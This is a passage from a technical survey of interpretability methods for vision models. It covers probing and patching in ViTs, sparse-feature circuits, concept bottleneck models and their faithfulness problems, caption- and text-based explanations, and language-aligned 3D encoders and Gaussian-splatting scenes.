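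| Token and layers | Can a probe read the count? | Does patching change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Object tokens, middle layers | poorly | yes |
| Object tokens, final layers | yes, over 90 per cent | no |
| Class token, middle layers | yes, about 90 per cent | no |
| Class token, final layers | yes | yes |

A description such as "holds the number of objects" would be true of the object tokens in the final layers, but useless for explaining the answer. This is partly because the classifier reads only the class token, so nothing in a patch token can reach the output after the last attention step. The object tokens in the middle layers do influence the answer, although probe results would suggest they can be ignored.

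Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still adding partial information from the object tokens to the class token in the middle layers, which would explain why replacing the class token has no lasting effect. They call this account preliminary. They checked 20 pairs of images on one small model, and counting two kinds of plain black shape is far simpler than what a model has to do with photographs.

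### Following features from layer to layer

One token or feature can explain only a step. To describe a whole decision, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) links sparse features across all the layers into a graph, and picks out a small part of it, called a circuit. It covers an ordinary ViT trained on class labels, CLIP and DINOv2. The features' activations are averages over all tokens, because a graph with hundreds of separate tokens would be unreadable. The importance of the link from feature $u$ to a later feature $d$ is

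$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u - u'),$$

where $m$ is the score of the target class relative to the average class, and $u'$ is the feature's median activation. If $u$ is 2 above its median, each unit of $u$ adds 0.5 to $d$, and each unit of $d$ adds 3 to the score, the link is worth 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3. The method selects the most important features in the last layer, then the features in the layer before with the strongest links to those, and so on back to the start.

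For a picture of a Granny Smith apple, the resulting circuit in ViT-B/16 has mostly "green" features in layers 0 to 5. "Round shape" appears in layer 6 and "round fruit" in layer 8. From layer 9 on, the dominant feature is active only for Granny Smiths. These names come from a set of about 6,600 features that the researchers annotated by hand.

The circuit's coverage is the share of the class score that it restores on its own,

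$$\frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{empty})}{m(\text{full}) - m(\text{empty})}.$$

If the score is 12 with all features, 2 with none and 11 with the circuit, the coverage is 0.9. The table gives averages, in per cent, over 1,500 ImageNet images and a range of circuit sizes.

| Circuit made of | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 30.2 | 27.5 | 27.0 |
| Features chosen by ordinary gradients | 64.9 | 58.9 | 50.7 |
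| Features chosen by the full method | 94.1 | 85.1 | 82.3 |
| Neurons chosen by the full method | 61.4 | 42.8 | 32.4 |

The full method selects features by their links and also corrects the noisy gradients of ViTs. Sparse features recover much more than neurons do, which supports using them as the parts of the explanation. But the averages include circuits far larger than the Granny Smith circuit, which has three features per layer, so the 94 per cent figure does not apply to the small circuit that people can read. The links also summarise what attention and the MLPs do without explaining how they do it.

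An experiment in the same study tests some of the feature names. The circuit for "freight car" contained a "graffiti" feature, because freight cars in ImageNet are often covered in graffiti. The researchers looked for such misleading features in seven classes, removed them, and tested whether the model could tell pictures of the real class from ones with only the misleading cue. On a scale where 1 is perfect, performance rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while ImageNet accuracy fell by 0.1 points. An existing method that analyses each class's entire training set reached 0.917. Other researchers had chosen the test pictures by what they show, so removing a feature with a badly wrong name would probably not have produced this gain.

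Ding and colleagues traced paths through CLIP for ideas such as "angry". Their recovery results cannot be compared with the figures of 82 and 94 per cent, because their test used icons and added back some features from outside the paths. The features on these paths come from transcoders, which predict an MLP layer's output from its input, whereas an SAE reconstructs a single vector. A path through transcoder features can therefore follow the MLP's computation more closely. However, Ding and colleagues keep only links that raise the target's score, so the explanation leaves out features that count against "angry".

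Most of the flow along these paths passes through the early and middle layers. Features for colours and shapes dominate throughout, while features for objects gain a larger share later. For icons that consist mainly of a written word, the flow instead runs from simple shapes to text features. This route is much weaker in DINOv2, which was trained without captions, as expected if the text labels are right.

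Annotators judged 300 strong links between a feature's word and the target idea to check whether the words along the paths make sense. Where they reached a majority, they found a specific relation in 74.6 per cent of links, compared with 22.9 per cent when the researchers swapped in the wrong target. This is an easy comparison because a feature can only receive words for things present in the icon, and almost anything in an icon for "angry" is more closely related to anger than to a random idea. Weak links from the same icons would have been a stricter control.

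### When an intervention misleads

An edit can put the model into a state that no real image produces. Gemma 3's encoder represents an image as 4,096 tokens, and the SAE represents each token with 25 active features. Steering adds one direction to all 4,096 tokens of a white image, and the later layers may not process such an input sensibly. Even without steering, Gemma 3 27B described the white image as a stylised bird in flight, while the smaller versions correctly reported a blank space. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that the unnatural input may have caused this error. CaFE's insertion test raises the same concern because it places patches on a blank canvas.

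The result also depends on the strength of the edit. Gu and colleagues compared two ways of strengthening a class-token feature in DINOv3. Following the gradient directly made the reconstructed picture collapse once the edit exceeded about 1 per cent of the overall size of the patch tokens. When they combined the directions of patch features instead, the target feature kept rising until the edit reached about 20 per cent. An experiment at a single strength could therefore have found a strong effect, no effect or a ruined image. The result is easier to interpret if the experiment tries several strengths and stays within the range that the feature reaches on real photographs.

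A large effect may also have little to do with which features were chosen. In the residual replacement experiments on the ordinary ViT, removing random features reduced the class score by 78 per cent on average, compared with 99.6 per cent for the selected features. The 99.6 per cent figure is therefore much weaker evidence than it would seem without the random comparison.

The opposite error occurs when a backup pathway hides a feature's effect. Suppose a model recognises a fire engine by its red paint or its ladder, and either is enough for a score of 10. Removing the "red" or "ladder" feature alone leaves the score at 10, but removing both drops it to 2. Testing one feature at a time would suggest that neither matters. A gradient could also miss them, because a small change to either doesn't change the score.

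Something like this may happen in the counting model. Huang and Chang took the tokens of up to three objects from an image with four objects and patched them into a run on an image with only one, and the model never answered four. The count may be spread over more tokens than they replaced, or the tokens might contain only a rough count. Ding and colleagues also caution that information outside their circuits can still contribute to the prediction. Removing features in groups can expose a backup that single removals miss, but the number of possible groups grows so quickly that researchers can test only a few.

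## Explaining a single prediction in words

A circuit traces a prediction through many features, and someone has to name each feature and test that name. Another approach is to build a classifier that can only use named concepts, so the explanation comes with the prediction. A concept bottleneck model scores every image on concepts such as "red crest" or "short beak", and its final layer predicts the class from those scores alone. A user can see which scores led to "cardinal", correct one that looks wrong, and check whether the prediction changes.

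The first concept bottlenecks learned to score concepts from images in which people had marked every concept. Marking images this way is expensive, so later versions usually get the concepts from a language model and the scores from CLIP or a similar model.

### From an image vector to a class

Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, built one of the best-known versions, LaBo, as follows:

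1. Ask GPT-3 to describe each class, for instance what an axolotl looks like, and collect 500 sentences per class.
2. Split the sentences into short phrases with a second language model, and delete the class names.
3. Keep the same number of phrases for every class. Prefer phrases that CLIP matches to few classes and that cover different aspects of the class.
4. Score each image on every phrase with CLIP, and train a linear layer to predict the class from the scores.

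With $x$ for CLIP's image vector, $T(c)$ for the text vector of phrase $c$ and $W_{y,c}$ for the weight of that phrase for class $y$, the classifier is

$$s_c = x\cdot T(c), \qquad \hat{y} = \arg\max_y \sum_c W_{y,c}\, s_c .$$

The explanation lists the phrases with the largest products $W_{y,c}\,s_c$. A softmax keeps all the weights positive, and each class's weights initially favour the phrases GPT-3 wrote for that class.

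Step 3 scores how selective a phrase $c$ is as $D(c)=\sum_y p(y\mid c)\log p(y\mid c)$, where $p(y\mid c)$ is class $y$'s share of the phrase's total similarity to all classes. A phrase that matches only one class scores 0, and one that matches two classes equally scores −0.69.

Yang and colleagues tested LaBo with CLIP ViT-L/14 on 11 datasets, from everyday objects to skin tumours. With one training image per class, its average accuracy was 63.4 per cent, compared with 51.7 for a linear probe on the same image vectors. With all the training images, the probe was more accurate, at 87.4 per cent compared with 85.7 for LaBo. GPT-3's descriptions therefore help most when there are few images to learn from.

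GPT-3 wrote these descriptions without seeing the images. When asked about the flower "bird of paradise", it described birds until the researchers adapted the prompt. In *Caption Bottleneck Models*, Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) point out that LaBo's explanations can include where a bird breeds, which a photograph of its plumage doesn't show. CLIP still computes a similarity between the image and such a phrase, and the linear layer can use that similarity.

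Label-free concept bottlenecks extend the idea to networks other than CLIP. GPT-3 again generates concepts from the class names, and CLIP scores the training images on them. A linear map $W_c$ is trained to predict those scores from the network's own features $f(x)$, and a second linear map $W_f$ predicts the class from these predicted scores.

### Why random words can do as well

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that two linear maps in a row are equivalent to one:

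$$\hat{y} = W_f\,(W_c f(x)) = (W_f W_c)\, f(x).$$

Suppose an ordinary linear classifier $V$ works well on the features. If the rows of $W_c$ span the whole feature space, there is a matrix $W_c^{+}$ for which $W_c^{+}W_c$ is the identity. Setting $W_f = V W_c^{+}$ then gives exactly the predictions of $V$, whatever the rows of $W_c$ are called.

Suppose each image's features are two numbers, and an ordinary classifier uses the first as the score for "cat" and the second as the score for "dog". The bottleneck has only two concepts, "record" at (1, 1) and "handle" at (1, −1). An image at (3, 1) scores 4 for "record" and 2 for "handle".

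| Class | Weight of "record" | Weight of "handle" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| Dog | 0.5 | −0.5 | 2 − 1 = 1 |

The scores match the ordinary classifier's, but the explanation attributes "cat" two-thirds to "record" and one-third to "handle". LaBo forbids negative weights, but that alone does not prevent such an explanation. Adding 1 to the weight of "handle" for both classes makes every weight positive and raises both scores by 2, so the prediction is still "cat".

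There are usually enough concepts for this to work. CLIP ViT-L/14's image vectors have 768 numbers, and a bottleneck with only one phrase for each ImageNet class would have 1,000 phrases.

Tapli and colleagues tested the argument on a ResNet-50 with ImageNet100, a subset of 100 classes. One concept list contained random strings such as "hboxpfschan", and another contained words from Wikipedia's page on Roman law. Linear bottlenecks reached more than 85 per cent accuracy with either list, compared with 91.3 per cent for a linear probe without concepts. Replacing relevant concepts with random strings made almost no difference.

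Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, show that the number of concepts can be smaller than the number of features. Suppose the features really vary in only $m$ dimensions, so that $f(x)=Uz$ with $z$ a list of $m$ numbers. A random matrix $P$ with at least $m$ rows turns them into meaningless "concept scores" $c=\sigma(P f(x))$, where $\sigma$ is a function that can be undone, such as tanh. The original features are then

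$$f(x) = U(PU)^{\dagger}\,\sigma^{-1}(c),$$

where $\dagger$ marks the pseudoinverse, and a classifier that performs this calculation loses nothing. With the convolutional CLIP ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, accuracy rose steadily with the number of random vectors. Bottlenecks with real concepts did only marginally better than random ones of the same size. Both experiments used convolutional networks, but the algebra applies equally to the class token of a ViT.

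Information can also leak through a single score. Suppose the score for "red" is always 0.71 for fire engines and 0.74 for tomatoes. The final layer can use the difference to distinguish the two, although both are red. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) addresses this by adding a second training task. An ordinary bottleneck predicts each concept from its part of the representation, and the modified version also predicts that part from the concept. If knowing "red" is enough to predict the score, the final layer can't use the score to tell tomatoes from fire engines. Passing on only a yes or no for each concept also reduces leakage, but Cagliyan and colleagues note that it lowers accuracy considerably.

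A bottleneck with sensible words may still give correct explanations. Its scores may be correct, and its final layer may use them as the names suggest. But high accuracy is no evidence that it does, although researchers often present it as a sign that a model can be made interpretable with little loss of accuracy.

### Fewer concepts and better labels

The most direct remedy is to limit how many concepts each class may use. If each class can have only five nonzero weights, the final layer can no longer combine hundreds of unrelated words into an arbitrary direction, and the list of concepts is short enough for a person to read. Cagliyan and colleagues report that VLG-CBM, a bottleneck with such a limit, reached 65.7 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-100 with five concepts per class. Its average over limits from 5 to 30 was 66.5 per cent, so the extra concepts added little. A linear probe on the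 same kind of backbone, CLIP's ResNet-50, reaches 70.1 per cent.

Tapli and colleagues instead put a non-linear layer before the concept scores, so that the two maps no longer merge into one. Accuracy on ImageNet100 was then 85.5 per cent with relevant concepts and about 25 points lower, at roughly 60 per cent, with random words. Guessing would give 1 per cent, so a good deal of information still gets through with random words. They also trained the final layer to imitate a linear probe, which raised accuracy by about three points, and they recommend checking the resulting models for leakage.

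They also propose a way to reject unsuitable words before training. For each image, they take the 100 concepts with the highest scores, turn the scores into probabilities and compute the entropy, which is low if a few concepts stand out and can be at most ln 100, or about 4.61. On ImageNet100, the entropy averaged 3.66 with relevant concepts and 4.50 with concepts from Roman law. On CUB's bird photographs, the averages were much closer, at 4.31 with human-written attributes and 4.49 with Roman law concepts. The measure may therefore be least useful for distinguishing similar classes.

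Visual grounding is meant to improve the scores themselves. VLG-CBM runs Grounding DINO, a text-prompted object detector, and counts a concept as present only if the detector finds it in the image. Schmalwasser and colleagues tested this and other sources of labels on synthetic pictures of shapes whose true colour, form and texture were known. They compared each bottleneck's learned final layer with a fixed rule that derives the class from the true meaning of the concepts. If the score for "striped" measures stripes, the fixed rule should work as well as the learned layer.

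| Source of the concept labels, all figures in per cent | Concept scores correct | Accuracy with learned layer | Accuracy with fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of picture | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| True labels, a quarter of them wrong at random | 98 | 100 | 98 |
| True labels, but from abstract patterns | 77 | 100 | 21 |
| CLIP | 56 | 99 | 54 |
| Grounding DINO | 85 | 100 | 4 |

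Guessing would be right about 3 per cent of the time. The learned layer reaches at least 99 per cent accuracy in every row, including the last, where the concept scores are almost useless for their stated purpose. Those scores can still be 85 per cent correct, probably because most concepts are absent from most pictures, so "no" is usually the right answer.

The second row shows that random mistakes do little harm. With $\tilde{c}(x)$ for the label a concept received and $c^{*}(x)$ for the true one, training settles on the right concept if

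$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\tilde{c}(x)-c^{*}(x))\otimes f(x)\right]=0,$$

that is, if the mistakes are unrelated to the features. A labeller that reports a boat whenever there is water breaks this condition, and more images of the same kind would not help. The test was hard on Grounding DINO, which learned from natural photographs and had to label geometric shapes on a white background. It would probably do better on birds, where the fixed rule is harder to write down.

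### Concepts from the model's own features

Grounding checks whether a concept is in the picture, but the network may not represent that concept at all. Two bottlenecks from 2026 therefore start with sparse features of the network and look for words afterwards. Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, do this for CLIP ViT-L/14:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's image vectors, and find the images that activate each feature most.
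2. Have the vision-language model Llama-3.2-11B describe those images, and have the language model DeepSeek-V3 condense the descriptions into candidate phrases.
3. Ask the language model to rate the phrases, and drop those that are not visible, don't help to tell the classes apart, or describe shortcuts such as the background.
4. Choose a set of phrases whose text vectors together rebuild the image vectors well.
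5. Write each image vector as a weighted sum of a few phrase vectors, discard the remainder, and classify the sum.

The class scores are $\sum_j w_j W^{\top}c_j + b$, where $w_j$ is the weight of phrase $j$ and $c_j$ is its text vector, so each phrase adds a separate term to the scores. This bottleneck averaged 87.0 per cent accuracy over LaBo's 11 datasets, close to the linear probe's 87.4. On three of these datasets, 300 phrases gave nearly full accuracy, regardless of the number of classes.

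Step 5 discards everything the phrases miss, so the classifier cannot use it. But step 3 can hide a real dependence. CLIP may recognise ships partly by the water, but the bottleneck has no phrase for water. The classifier must either do without that information or get it through a phrase whose vector overlaps with it. In the second case, the explanation would list something about the ship instead of the water.

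Some of the published explanations raise this kind of doubt. The phrase "an animal with a black-tipped tail" is among the top three for both a cockerel and a Tibetan terrier, whose other phrases include "a dark brown creature with black and white stripes". In a study, 39 volunteers rated the explanations above those made from phrases that a language model had written from class names alone. They judged whether the phrases referred to something visible, described the image and had a clear causal link to the label. Judging the causal link means judging whether a phrase seems a sensible reason for the label, so the ratings measure plausibility.

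Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, present what they call a language-aligned concept foundation model, in which the concepts also have a location. They take patch tokens from CLIP ViT-B/16, smooth them so that similar regions get similar vectors, and train a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 features, 12 of them active per patch. To find which features are special cases of others, they measure how often feature $i$ is active on patches where feature $j$ is:

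$$C_{ij} = \frac{\sum_{p:\,i,j\ \text{active}} A_{jp}}{\sum_{p:\,j\ \text{active}} A_{jp}},$$

where $A_{jp}$ is the strength of $j$ on patch $p$. If $j$ has strengths 3 and 1 on two patches and $i$ is active only on the first, the value is 0.75. Above a threshold, $i$ becomes the parent of $j$, as "turtle" might be for "leatherback turtle". The method adds the parents' directions to the child's before looking for the nearest word.

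For classification, the researchers combine each feature's activations across patches and train a linear layer on the result. The table compares this bottleneck with others on CLIP ViT-B/16.

| Classifier | Source of the words | ImageNet, per cent | Places365, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | none | 80.2 | 55.1 |
| Label-free bottleneck | GPT-3, from class names | 75.4 | 50.6 |
| LaBo | GPT-3, from class names | 78.9 | not reported |
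| Discover-then-Name | word list, matched by CLIP | 79.5 | 55.1 |
| CFM | larger word list, matched by CLIP | 78.9 | 55.4 |

The last two methods find their features first and name them later, so shuffling all the names would leave the accuracy unchanged, and the names need separate evidence. Wittenmayer and colleagues showed each of about 1,000 features to five people, who rated more than half of the features as mostly or completely consistent. GPT-5-mini also judged whether the ten strongest named concepts for a photograph appeared in it, and CFM did better than the other methods tested.

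In their captioning experiment, they connected the concept layer to a small language model that writes captions, then removed one concept at a time to see how the output changed. Removing "cake" took the cake out of one caption but left the drink, and removing "drink" did the reverse. This example was selected, but a wrongly named concept would have been easy to notice.

### Captions as the bottleneck

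Cagliyan and colleagues use ordinary text instead of a list of concepts. The vision-language model Qwen3-VL writes several captions for each image, and a program replaces class names and broader group names with terms such as "the object". A text classifier, RoBERTa, then predicts the class from each caption, and the method averages the predictions. Since the classifier receives no image features, it cannot reconstruct them the way the linear layer does with random words.

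To find the phrases that mattered, the method deletes a phrase $w$ from the caption $t$ and measures the drop in the score of the class,

$$\Delta(w) = \max\left(0,\; z_y(t) - z_y(t\setminus w)\right).$$

If the score for "cardinal" is 8 with "red crest" in the caption and 5 without it, the phrase gets a score of 3. Unlike most of the methods above, this directly measures an effect on the output. However, a phrase that counts against the class gets zero, and the phrases come only from images that the classifier got right.

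Accuracy was 81.1 per cent on CIFAR-100, 76.9 on CUB and 73.9 on ImageNet. Tapli and colleagues' bottleneck reached 92.5, 86.7 and 81.6, using stronger image encoders for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Captions therefore probably lose some visual detail that matters for classification.

Cagliyan and colleagues also took the 20 classes with the most errors in each dataset and added the top phrase for the correct class to every caption. Accuracy rose from 41.7 to 55.5 per cent on CUB and from 60.6 to 72.8 per cent on Flowers-102. This confirms that the classifier uses such phrases, but the test was easy to pass. The method had selected the phrases because they raise the score of that class, and the researchers added them whether or not the image showed what they describe.

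Part of each prediction also remains unexplained, because the captions come from Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model that nobody has explained. Qwen3-VL may recognise a cardinal and mention a red crest because cardinals usually have one, even if leaves hide it in the photograph. Removing the word "cardinal" afterwards would leave the crest in the caption. The explanation would be true of the text classifier, but it would not show why Qwen3-VL mentioned the crest. Cagliyan and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot explain an existing image classifier, since it replaces the classifier with a new one.

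### Explaining CLIP's own choice of class

A user who already relies on CLIP may want to keep its predictions. Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, leave both of CLIP's encoders as they are and change only the comparison between image and class name. Their method, EZPC, has a matrix $A$ with one column per concept. With $v$ for the image vector and $t_k$ for the text vector of class $k$, both written as rows, the new score is

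$$(vA)\cdot(t_kA) = \sum_j (vA)_j\,(t_kA)_j .$$

Each term is the contribution of one concept, and it is large if both the image and the class name match the concept strongly. The columns of $A$ start as CLIP's text vectors for concepts that GPT-3 proposed. Training then balances keeping the columns near those vectors against keeping the predictions near CLIP's, and the weight $\lambda$ sets the importance of the second aim.

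Ozdemir and colleagues call the explanations faithful by construction because the contributions add up to the score. This is true of EZPC's own score, but whether the explanations also apply to CLIP depends on how closely EZPC and CLIP agree. On ImageNet-100 with ViT-L/14, EZPC's combined accuracy on training classes and new classes was 82.2 per cent, compared with 82.8 for CLIP. The gap was larger on the full ImageNet with CLIP's ResNet-50, where EZPC reached 48.1 per cent and CLIP 53.0.

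The random-word problem also occurs here. The new score equals $vAA^{\top}t_k^{\top}$, so it reproduces CLIP's ranking whenever $AA^{\top}$ is a multiple of the identity. Many sets of columns satisfy this condition, including some that match no concept. The experiments with different values of $\lambda$ are consistent with this. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet-100, accuracy was 35.8 per cent at $\lambda = 0.01$, 68.2 at 1 and 69.5 at 10, compared with 69.3 for CLIP itself. At 100, however, unrelated concepts appeared among the strongest. The researchers mostly used a value of 1, which gives slightly less agreement with CLIP but better words.

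Because each contribution is a product, a concept can also rank highly mainly through the class name. For a picture of the sea, EZPC listed a hammock and a paddleboard, though neither was visible. "A pack of dholes" was among the concepts for the cardinal. The sea example can still be informative, since CLIP's text vector for "sea" may lie near those for hammocks, but the list would mislead a reader who takes it as a description of the photograph.

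### Sentences about an unmodified classifier

For a classifier with no text encoder, the oldest way to get a fluent explanation is to train a text generator on reasons that people have written. Given an image $x_i$, the classifier's answer $\hat{y}_i$ and a human reason $r_i$, training maximises

$$\sum_i \log p_\theta\left(r_i \mid x_i, \hat{y}_i\right).$$

The best generator under this objective writes what an annotator would write about the image and label. Suppose one classifier recognises cardinals by their crest and another by the snow in the background. If both predict "cardinal" for the same image, the generator receives the same input and gives the same reason, probably the crest. Feeding it the classifier's internal features makes a different answer possible, but the objective still rewards agreement with the annotators, so the generator would lose score by mentioning snow where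 people had written "red crest". Jacovi and Goldberg used a generator of this kind as their example of explanations that are plausible but not faithful.

A classifier can ignore a generated explanation even when it receives that explanation as input. In the explanation bottleneck model described by Cagliyan and colleagues, the final classifier receives both the generated explanation and the image features, so it could classify from the features alone. Replacing the explanation with one from another image would show how much the prediction depends on the text.

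At ICLR 2025, Fawaz Sammani and Nikos Deligiannis presented a zero-shot method for generating natural language explanations without human-written explanations. The last layer of an ordinary classifier contains one weight vector per class, and every class has a name. A small network learns to map the text vector of each name to the matching weight vector. It can then map any other text into the classifier's feature space, where the method compares it with the features of an image. The method works with both convolutional networks and transformers and does not change the classifier.

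The words in this method are represented by a text encoder. If that encoder places "striped" near "zebra", the small network will probably place "striped" near the classifier's zebra weights. An image that the classifier recognised as a zebra from its outline would then match "striped" too. Only an image that shows one without the other, such as a zebra with its stripes painted out, would expose the mistake. The same was true of the aligner that confused fish with water.

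*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* introduces TEXTER, which finds the neurons that contributed most to a prediction and strengthens them before an aligner sends the image's feature vector to CLIP. Without this step, the resulting words describe what is in the picture, including things that had no influence on the class. Suppose a classifier's features contain 5 units of "dog" and 4 of "lawn", and only "dog" has a weight for the predicted class. The unmodified vector would match "a dog on a lawn", while the strengthened one would move towards "a dog". For transformers, a sparse autoencoder helps to separate the features.

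Deletion and insertion can test the selection of neurons. Removing the chosen neurons should lower the class score faster than removing others, and restoring them first should raise it sooner. Neither test shows whether the aligner matched those neurons to the right words.

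## Text queries over 3D shapes and scenes

To highlight the chairs in a scanned room when someone types "chair", software compares a vector for each point in the room with CLIP's text vector for "chair" and colours the point by their similarity. Whether the heat map explains anything about a 3D model depends on where the point vectors came from. In some systems a 3D encoder computes them from the geometry, while in others an image model computes them from pictures and the software projects them onto the scene.

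### Training a 3D encoder to match CLIP

The usual training data for a 3D encoder of this kind are triplets of a shape, a picture of it and a description. Lobo and colleagues write the training loss as

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{S\leftrightarrow I} + \mathcal{L}_{S\leftrightarrow T}.$$

Each term is CLIP's contrastive loss. The first term matches shapes $S$ with images $I$, and the second matches shapes with texts $T$. CLIP's encoders often stay fixed, so training moves only the shape's vector, towards CLIP's vectors for the matching image and text. ULIP established this approach. OpenShape then trained on larger and more varied collections of 3D objects, and Uni3D adapted ViT designs to point clouds. All three can classify new shapes from class names, as CLIP does with images.

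These encoders were built mainly to describe whole objects. They can recognise a chair, but *PatchAlign3D* (2026) notes that they are poor at locating its parts. A heat map needs a vector for each point or small region, so the encoder has to be trained on texts that describe regions.

### Vectors for points and parts

Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Mosaic3D*, produced such texts automatically for more than 30,000 indoor scenes. Segmentation models outline regions in the photographs of each scene, and a vision-language model describes each region. A program then assigns the description to the 3D points that are visible there. The result is 5.6 million descriptions. For a point $i$ in the region with description $k$, the encoder's loss is

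$$-\log\frac{e^{s_{ik}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}},$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between the point's vector and the text vector of description $j$, divided by a learned temperature. The encoder is a convolutional network for sparse 3D data, not a transformer.

On ScanNet, a collection of scanned rooms, Mosaic3D reached a mean intersection over union (mIoU) of 68.1 per cent with 20 classes and 15.7 per cent with 200, excluding walls, floors and ceilings. It was trained without human labels, but its training descriptions often contained the class names used in the test. When Lee and colleagues replaced those names with general terms such as "object", the score with 200 classes fell to 10.5 per cent. Training on descriptions from another dataset, SceneVerse, gave 13.6 per cent with the names and 4.7 per cent without them. A good part of these scores therefore comes from words that appeared in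 training, and queries that use less common words will probably work less well.

*PatchAlign3D* labels the parts of single objects. Its encoder is a 12-layer transformer that receives 2,048 points, with coordinates but no colours, and groups them into 128 patches of 32 points each. Training has two stages:

1. Render each shape from several viewpoints, compute DINOv2's features on the pictures, and train the 3D encoder to predict the average feature for each patch.
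2. Freeze everything except the last transformer layer, and train that layer and a linear map to match the patches with part names.

The part names come from Gemini 1.5, which described outlined regions of rendered pictures in one word each. A patch can lie across two parts. If 24 of its 32 points belong to a leg and 8 to the seat, its target is 0.75 for "leg" and 0.25 for "seat". With $y_{ij}$ for the target of patch $i$ and part $j$, and $\sigma(s_{ij})$ for the probability that the model gives the pair, the loss is

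$$-\sum_{i,j}\left[y_{ij}\log\sigma(s_{ij}) + (1-y_{ij})\log(1-\sigma(s_{ij}))\right].$$

The table gives the mIoU, in per cent, for finding named parts. PointCLIPv2 and COPS render pictures of each new shape and run an image model on them, while Find3D and PatchAlign3D process the points directly.

| Test shapes | PointCLIPv2 | COPS | Find3D | PatchAlign3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShapeNetPart, manufactured objects | 16.1 | 25.6 | 23.3 | 56.9 |
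| PartNetE, objects with finer parts | 23.8 | 27.0 | 16.4 | 41.4 |
| FAUST, human bodies | 13.6 | 30.4 | 63.2 | 67.8 |
| ScanObjectNN, real scans with clutter | 9.0 | 17.7 | 18.8 | 22.7 |

PatchAlign3D scores highest on all four, but on real scans its lead is small and every score is low. It was trained on the same shapes and part annotations as Find3D, so the large difference on ShapeNetPart comes from the model and training method. Skipping the first stage lowered its ShapeNetPart score from 56.9 to 50.5.

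The comparison with methods that render pictures is less clear because all the methods received plain part names such as "leg". According to *PatchAlign3D*, the rendering methods depend heavily on elaborate prompts written with a language model and do much worse with generic names, so their low scores partly reflect the wording of the queries.

### Projecting image features onto a scene

For scenes with many photographs, image models are still more accurate. In one comparison by Lee and colleagues, OpenMask3D, which runs CLIP on the photographs, and Mosaic3D labelled the same candidate objects, choosing from 200 classes. OpenMask3D reached an average precision of 15.4 per cent, compared with 11.8 for Mosaic3D, but it took 47 seconds per scene while Mosaic3D took one.

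A faster option is to run CLIP on the photographs once and store its vectors in the scene. LERF, published in 2023, stores them in a radiance field, a neural network that learns from photographs what a scene looks like from any position. It uses CLIP vectors of square image patches at several sizes, which gives blurred boundaries between objects. LangSplat (2024) uses 3D Gaussians and works as follows:

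1. Reconstruct the scene as Gaussians from photographs with known camera positions.
2. Divide each photograph into regions with SAM, a general segmentation model, at three levels of detail.
3. Encode each region with CLIP, and give the resulting vector to every pixel in the region.
4. Compress these vectors from 512 numbers to 3 with an autoencoder trained on this scene.
5. Give each Gaussian a vector of 3 numbers, and adjust these vectors until rendering them reproduces the pixel vectors in every photograph.

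To answer a query, LangSplat renders the vectors from a chosen viewpoint, decodes them to 512 numbers and compares each pixel with the text. Rendering works as it does for colour. With $f_i$ for the vector of Gaussian $i$ and $\alpha_i$ for its opacity at the pixel, counting from the front, the rendered vector is

$$F = \sum_i f_i\, e_i, \qquad e_i = \alpha_i\prod_{j<i}(1-\alpha_j).$$

If the first two Gaussians have opacities of 0.6 and 0.5, the first has a weight of 0.6 and the second has a weight of (1 − 0.6) × 0.5 = 0.2.

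Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LangSplatV2*, found that decoding took most of the time once they had fixed some simpler delays. They replaced the autoencoder with a dictionary. A scene can contain millions of Gaussians but far fewer kinds of thing, so the method learns 64 vectors $s_l$ for the whole scene and writes each Gaussian's vector as a weighted sum of only four of them:

$$f_i = \sum_{l=1}^{64} w_{il}\, s_l.$$

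Because rendering is also a weighted sum, the software can render the weights first and then multiply them by the dictionary. All the vectors in the next table come from OpenCLIP ViT-B/16.

| | LangSplat | LangSplatV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Objects located correctly, LERF scenes, per cent | 84.3 | 84.1 |
| Segmentation IoU, LERF scenes, per cent | 51.4 | 59.9 |
| Segmentation IoU, Mip-NeRF360 scenes, per cent | 57.3 | 69.4 |
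| Time per query, milliseconds | 122.1 | 2.6 |

The dictionary resembles that of a sparse autoencoder, but it covers only the CLIP vectors of a single scene. Naming its 64 entries would list what CLIP detects in that scene.

### When only the rendered mixture has a meaning

Training through rendering requires the mixed vector at each pixel to match CLIP, but not the vector of any single Gaussian. Suppose the vector for "mug" is (1, 0), and a pixel mixes 60 per cent of a front Gaussian with 40 per cent of one behind it. If their vectors are (1, 2) and (1, −3), the rendered pixel matches "mug" exactly, but the Gaussians themselves have cosine similarities to "mug" of only 0.45 and 0.32. Photographs from other angles mix the Gaussians in different proportions, which narrows the range of possible vectors but may not determine them uniquely.

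*Dr. Splat* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) adapted LangSplat to select Gaussians directly by their similarity to a query, then rendered the selected Gaussians to score the result. On the LERF scenes, this version's mIoU was 9.8 per cent, compared with the 51.4 per cent that Li and colleagues report for LangSplat's usual rendered maps. LangSplat's compression of CLIP vectors contributes to the low score, because its decoder was trained on vectors from whole image regions, not those of single Gaussians.

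Dr. Splat avoids both problems by assigning CLIP vectors to Gaussians without training them through rendering. For each pixel, it finds the Gaussians that contribute most to the colour, and it gives each of them the pixel's CLIP vector with a weight equal to the contribution $e_i$. It then averages everything a Gaussian has received:

$$f_i = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\, f_j^{\text{region}}}{\sum_j w_{ij}}.$$

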